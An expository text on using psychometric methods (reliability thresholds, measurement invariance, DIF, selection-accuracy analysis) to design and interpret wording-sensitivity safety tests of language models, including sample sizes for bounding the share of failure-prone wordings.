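Researchers in very different fields apply the same few thresholds. *Differential pathways from arts and creative activities to student learning and wellbeing* accepts three scales for school pupils because each has an alpha above .70. *The Agency, Resources, and Institutional Structures for Sanitation-related Empowerment (ARISE) Scales* rejects equal loadings between India and Uganda for several scales because CFI changed by more than .01 and RMSEA by more than .015. *Using the Implementation Leadership Scale (ILS) for nutrition incentive programs* sorts items into the ETS categories for differential item functioning.

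People usually trace the reliability thresholds of .7 and .9 to Nunnally's 1978 textbook on psychometric theory, which suggested .70 for early research and at least .90 for important decisions about individuals. The thresholds express a judgement about how much error is tolerable, and meeting them doesn't show that a particular model is safe enough. If traits and errors are normally distributed, a reliability of .7 puts about 82% of randomly chosen pairs of models in the right order, and .9 about 90%.

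Reliability estimates based on few models are very imprecise. If ten models answer under eight wordings and the average score has an estimated reliability of .70, the 95% interval runs from about .30 to .91. The reliability coefficient also depends on how much the models differ. For judge models, Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the correct scores and the same coefficient calculated from the correct verdicts. A tester can then see whether a low value comes from the judge or from the answers it judged being too alike.

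Cheung and Rensvold derived the .01 limit on CFI change from simulations of two groups of a few hundred people. The rule works less well with few respondents. In the invented factor analysis of eight items, it would wrongly reject equal loadings about 14% of the time with 50 models, compared with about 0.2% with 200. For many groups, researchers have proposed a stricter limit of .004, based on simulations of 10 or 20 groups with 600 to 6,000 people each. A study with 20 wordings has a suitable number of groups for that limit, but it has far too few models, and the same models answer in every group.

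ETS designed its DIF categories to help people assemble exams. They could use questions with negligible DIF freely, but questions with large DIF only if the exam really needed them. For refusals, the same category can cover very different changes. An index just below 1, which counts as negligible, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5. A change of that size could be a drop in a refusal rate from 50% to 40%, or a rise in a rare failure rate from 1% to 1.5%. A developer might care a lot about either change.

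A small study can also make a large effect look harmless, because the index counts as large only if it is significantly greater than 1. With 30 models instead of the 240 in the earlier example, it would have to reach about 4.4, an odds ratio of 6.5. Wallin and Huang warn against borrowing category limits from a different DIF method.

### Different verdicts on the same scales

*A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions* (Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen, 2026) shows how much a verdict on invariance can depend on the method. It analysed 33 questionnaire scales from ICILS 2023, an international study of computer skills, using data from 132,889 students and 60,835 teachers in 31 countries and one German state.

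Each scale was tested with factor analysis and two item response models. The item response method fits one response curve per item for all countries, while allowing the countries to differ on the trait. It then calculates the RMSD, which measures how far a country's answers depart from the common curve. A scale passed if no item had an RMSD above .25 in any country.

| Test | Scales that passed, out of 33 |
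|---|---|
| Factor analysis, configural | 14 |
| Factor analysis, metric | 6 |
| Factor analysis, scalar | 1 |
| Item response model with equal discrimination | 32 |
| Item response model with varying discrimination | 31 |

The methods test different things, so some disagreement is expected. Factor analysis tests the whole structure at once, and Baghaei and colleagues suggest that its fit indices add up many small departures across 32 education systems. The RMSD measures only how well a common curve describes each item.

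But the cutoffs also explain much of the contrast. Of the 19 scales that failed the configural test, 16 had a CFI above the required .95 and failed only because of RMSEA. With an allowed drop in CFI of .010 instead of .004, ten scales would have passed the metric test instead of six. For the item response method, earlier researchers had recommended an RMSD limit of .10. None of the 33 scales would have passed at that limit, because each has at least one item above it in at least one country.

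The researchers don't claim to know which method is right, and real data can't show which one is, because nobody knows the true amount of non-invariance. Testers comparing wordings should therefore choose the method and cutoffs before seeing the results, and report the size of the differences as well as the verdict. Otherwise, they could easily pick whichever standard gives the answer they prefer.

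### Does a comparison need invariance at all?

The psychometricians Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that comparing group averages does not require scalar invariance. When scalar invariance fails, the group difference varies between items in a way that the trait doesn't explain. An average effect still exists, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. By this reasoning, a tester can report that polite wording lowers refusals by six points across 40 requests, even if the drop is much larger for some requests than for others.

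They also object to the usual remedies. If a tester frees different items for different wordings, they end up comparing each pair of wordings on a different set of items. Dropping the items that shift can also hide a real problem. For example, if politeness makes models careless about medication, deleting the medication requests would hide that.

Partial invariance and alignment work best when a few items shift a lot and the rest barely move. In Robitzsch and Lüdtke's experience with long cognitive tests, the shifts more often follow a roughly normal distribution centred on zero. A short test usually can't show which pattern is correct, so the choice of method depends on an assumption about the pattern. Robitzsch and Lüdtke consider it equally defensible to keep all the items, hold their parameters equal and treat the disagreement between items as extra uncertainty. For example, if the effect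 of a wording varies between requests with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 40 requests leave a standard error of 2.4 points. More models or runs would not reduce it.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue from international surveys that much non-invariance is an arithmetic effect of scales with fixed endpoints. When a country's average is close to an endpoint, its answers have little room to vary, which weakens the correlations between items even if people understand the questions the same way. They also found that non-invariance did not affect how the scales related to other variables. A language model's refusal rates have the same arithmetic problem when they are near 100%.

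Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories can handle scales with endpoints. They also object to replacing invariance tests with relationships to other variables, because comparing those relationships already assumes that the scores are comparable. They use two examples to show that violations of invariance can substantially distort conclusions. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, maintain their position and offer a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on such scales produce non-invariance.

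The endpoint argument doesn't explain every failure. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that psychologists rarely test invariance and that violations are frequent. In nearly half the comparisons that failed at the configural level, the groups differed in the number of factors, which is a more basic problem than a few shifted intercepts. This finding comes from exploratory analyses, which can also pick up chance patterns.

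How much invariance a language model test needs depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument is convincing for a fixed set of requests, since the average change in refusals describes the model's behaviour whatever its cause. It doesn't justify applying that average to other requests, because opposite changes on weapons and medical requests can cancel out. Attributing a change to "caution" requires evidence that the change is general, which invariance tests partly provide.

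### Measuring the effect on the decision

A more practical approach is to calculate how many decisions non-invariance would change. Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy*, explain a method for this that Millsap and Kwok introduced in 2004. Adapted to language models, it works as follows:

1. Fit a factor model in which all items work the same way under both wordings, and another in which the affected items can differ.
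2. Use each model to calculate how the trait and the total score vary together under each wording. If the trait has a variance of φ, their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{\phi}\,\sum_j \lambda_j}{\sqrt{\phi\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum_j \psi_j}}$$

3. Set a pass mark for the score and a matching level on the trait. This divides the language models into correct passes, false passes, correct fails and false fails.
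4. Compare the results from the two factor models.

In an invented example, half of all language models are cautious enough to be safe, and caution correlates at 0.9 with the test score. A new wording makes two items easier to pass for reasons unrelated to caution, which raises every total score by 0.3 standard deviations, but the pass mark stays the same.

| | No item shifts | Two items shift |
|---|---|---|
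| All models that pass | 50% | 62% |
| Safe models that pass | 86% | 95% |
| Unsafe models that pass | 14% | 29% |
| Passing models that are safe | 86% | 77% |

The shift doubles the share of unsafe models that pass. Equal and opposite shifts in the two items would have left the table unchanged. The effect also depends on the pass mark, so the tester should use the one that will apply in practice.

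Few researchers run the full analysis. Lai and colleagues found 79 empirical studies of invariance that cited Millsap and Kwok, and only one had run it on real data. They blame the lack of easy-to-use software and provide an R script.

*Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest* (Oberski, 2014) gives a method for estimating how much a result, such as the difference between two averages, would change if the tester dropped a particular invariance restriction. This is useful because a slight violation may not affect the result, and a statistical model that fits closely can still give a badly biased one.

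Both methods need a factor model, and therefore many respondents. With only a few models, a tester can instead apply the decision rule under each wording and count how often the decision changes. This doesn't require estimating a latent trait, and it would show if a model passes under seven wordings but fails under one.

### Why an average isn't enough for a safety limit

Suppose a company allows a failure rate of at most 5% and tests a model under 50 wordings. The model never fails under 45 of them and fails 20% of the time under the other five. Its average failure rate is 2%, so it passes, even though its failure rate under one wording in ten is four times the limit.

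A better standard error doesn't solve this. Treating the 50 wordings as a random sample gives a 95% interval for the average of roughly 0.3% to 3.7%, which is still below the limit. The interval correctly describes the average, but a user who phrases requests in one of the five bad ways faces a 20% failure rate. The company should therefore also limit how many wordings may have a failure rate above 5%.

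If a tester draws *n* wordings at random and none breaks the limit, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of all such wordings that would break it is

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of the tested wordings breaks the limit, up to 4.9% of all wordings could still break it after a test of 60, or up to 1.0% after a test of 300. If one tested wording breaks the limit, the tester needs at least 93 wordings in total to show that no more than 5% would.

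This formula assumes that the tester can recognise a bad wording. Ten requests per wording are too few, because a wording with a 20% failure rate would produce no failures 11% of the time. With 60 independent requests, a wording with a failure rate of 5% or more has at most a 4.6% chance of producing none. Testing 60 wordings this way takes 3,600 answers from one model. If none of them is a failure, the upper limit on the share of bad wordings is 5.1%, compared with 4.9% if the tester could recognise every bad wording.

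Requiring zero failures is a harsh standard. A wording with an acceptable failure rate of 1% still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60 requests. The rule suits behaviour that should almost never happen. For less serious failures, the tester can allow a few per wording and use more requests.

The wordings must also be a random sample of the kind that matters, such as messages from real users. Sixty paraphrases that one language model wrote in a single batch may resemble each other and miss the wordings that make the tested model fail.

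The failure rate in a random sample of wordings understates the risk from an adversary, who looks for bad wordings on purpose. Even if only 1% of wordings break the limit, someone who tries 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Someone who learns from each attempt will probably do better. A company worried about deliberate misuse therefore needs people or automated systems to search for failures, in addition to testing a random sample.

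### Choosing between perturbation tests and formal methods

The formal methods cost much more, mainly because they need many models. The table gives rough sizes for small studies.

| Method | Respondents | Answers | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation test | One model | 2,400 (60 requests, eight wordings, five runs) | This model's behaviour depends on these wordings by a certain amount |
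| Variance components | At least five models | 1,800 (15 requests, eight wordings, three runs) | A rough idea of which part of the design adds most error |
| Factor and DIF analysis | About 100 models | 24,000 (40 requests, two wordings, three runs) | A change is general or specific to certain requests, given the anchors |

Collecting 24,000 short answers may not cost much, but it is harder to find 100 reasonably independent models that resemble the one the company wants to release. A perturbation test avoids this problem by using that model itself.

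Perturbation tests miss a model that refuses everything unless they include harmless requests. On their own, they also can't show whether the model has become less cautious in general, though a company often doesn't need to know that before acting.

A sensible order is:

1. **Define the decision.** Write down the limit or the difference that would change it, and which wordings count.
2. **Run a perturbation test on the model itself.** Include repeated runs and requests that should get the opposite answer. If the model clearly breaks a safety limit under a realistic wording, it fails, and the tester can stop there.
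3. **Extend the sample if the model passes.** Draw enough wordings to make the upper limit on bad ones acceptable, then search for failures deliberately.
4. **Use a pilot to improve the design if scores are too noisy.** Messing compared ways of spending a fixed budget on a multiple-choice benchmark. Running each question three times under the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following the advice of a 30-item pilot.
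5. **Use factor and DIF analysis for claims about dispositions.** These include claims that one wording makes models less cautious in general, or that scores from different wordings belong on one scale. If too few models are available, report the changes in behaviour and leave the disposition out of it.
6. **Recalculate the decision under other reasonable assumptions.** Try different anchors and cutoffs, and report any that reverse it.

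If the two approaches seem to conflict, a failed perturbation test should take priority in a release decision, because invariant measurement does not make dangerous behaviour acceptable.
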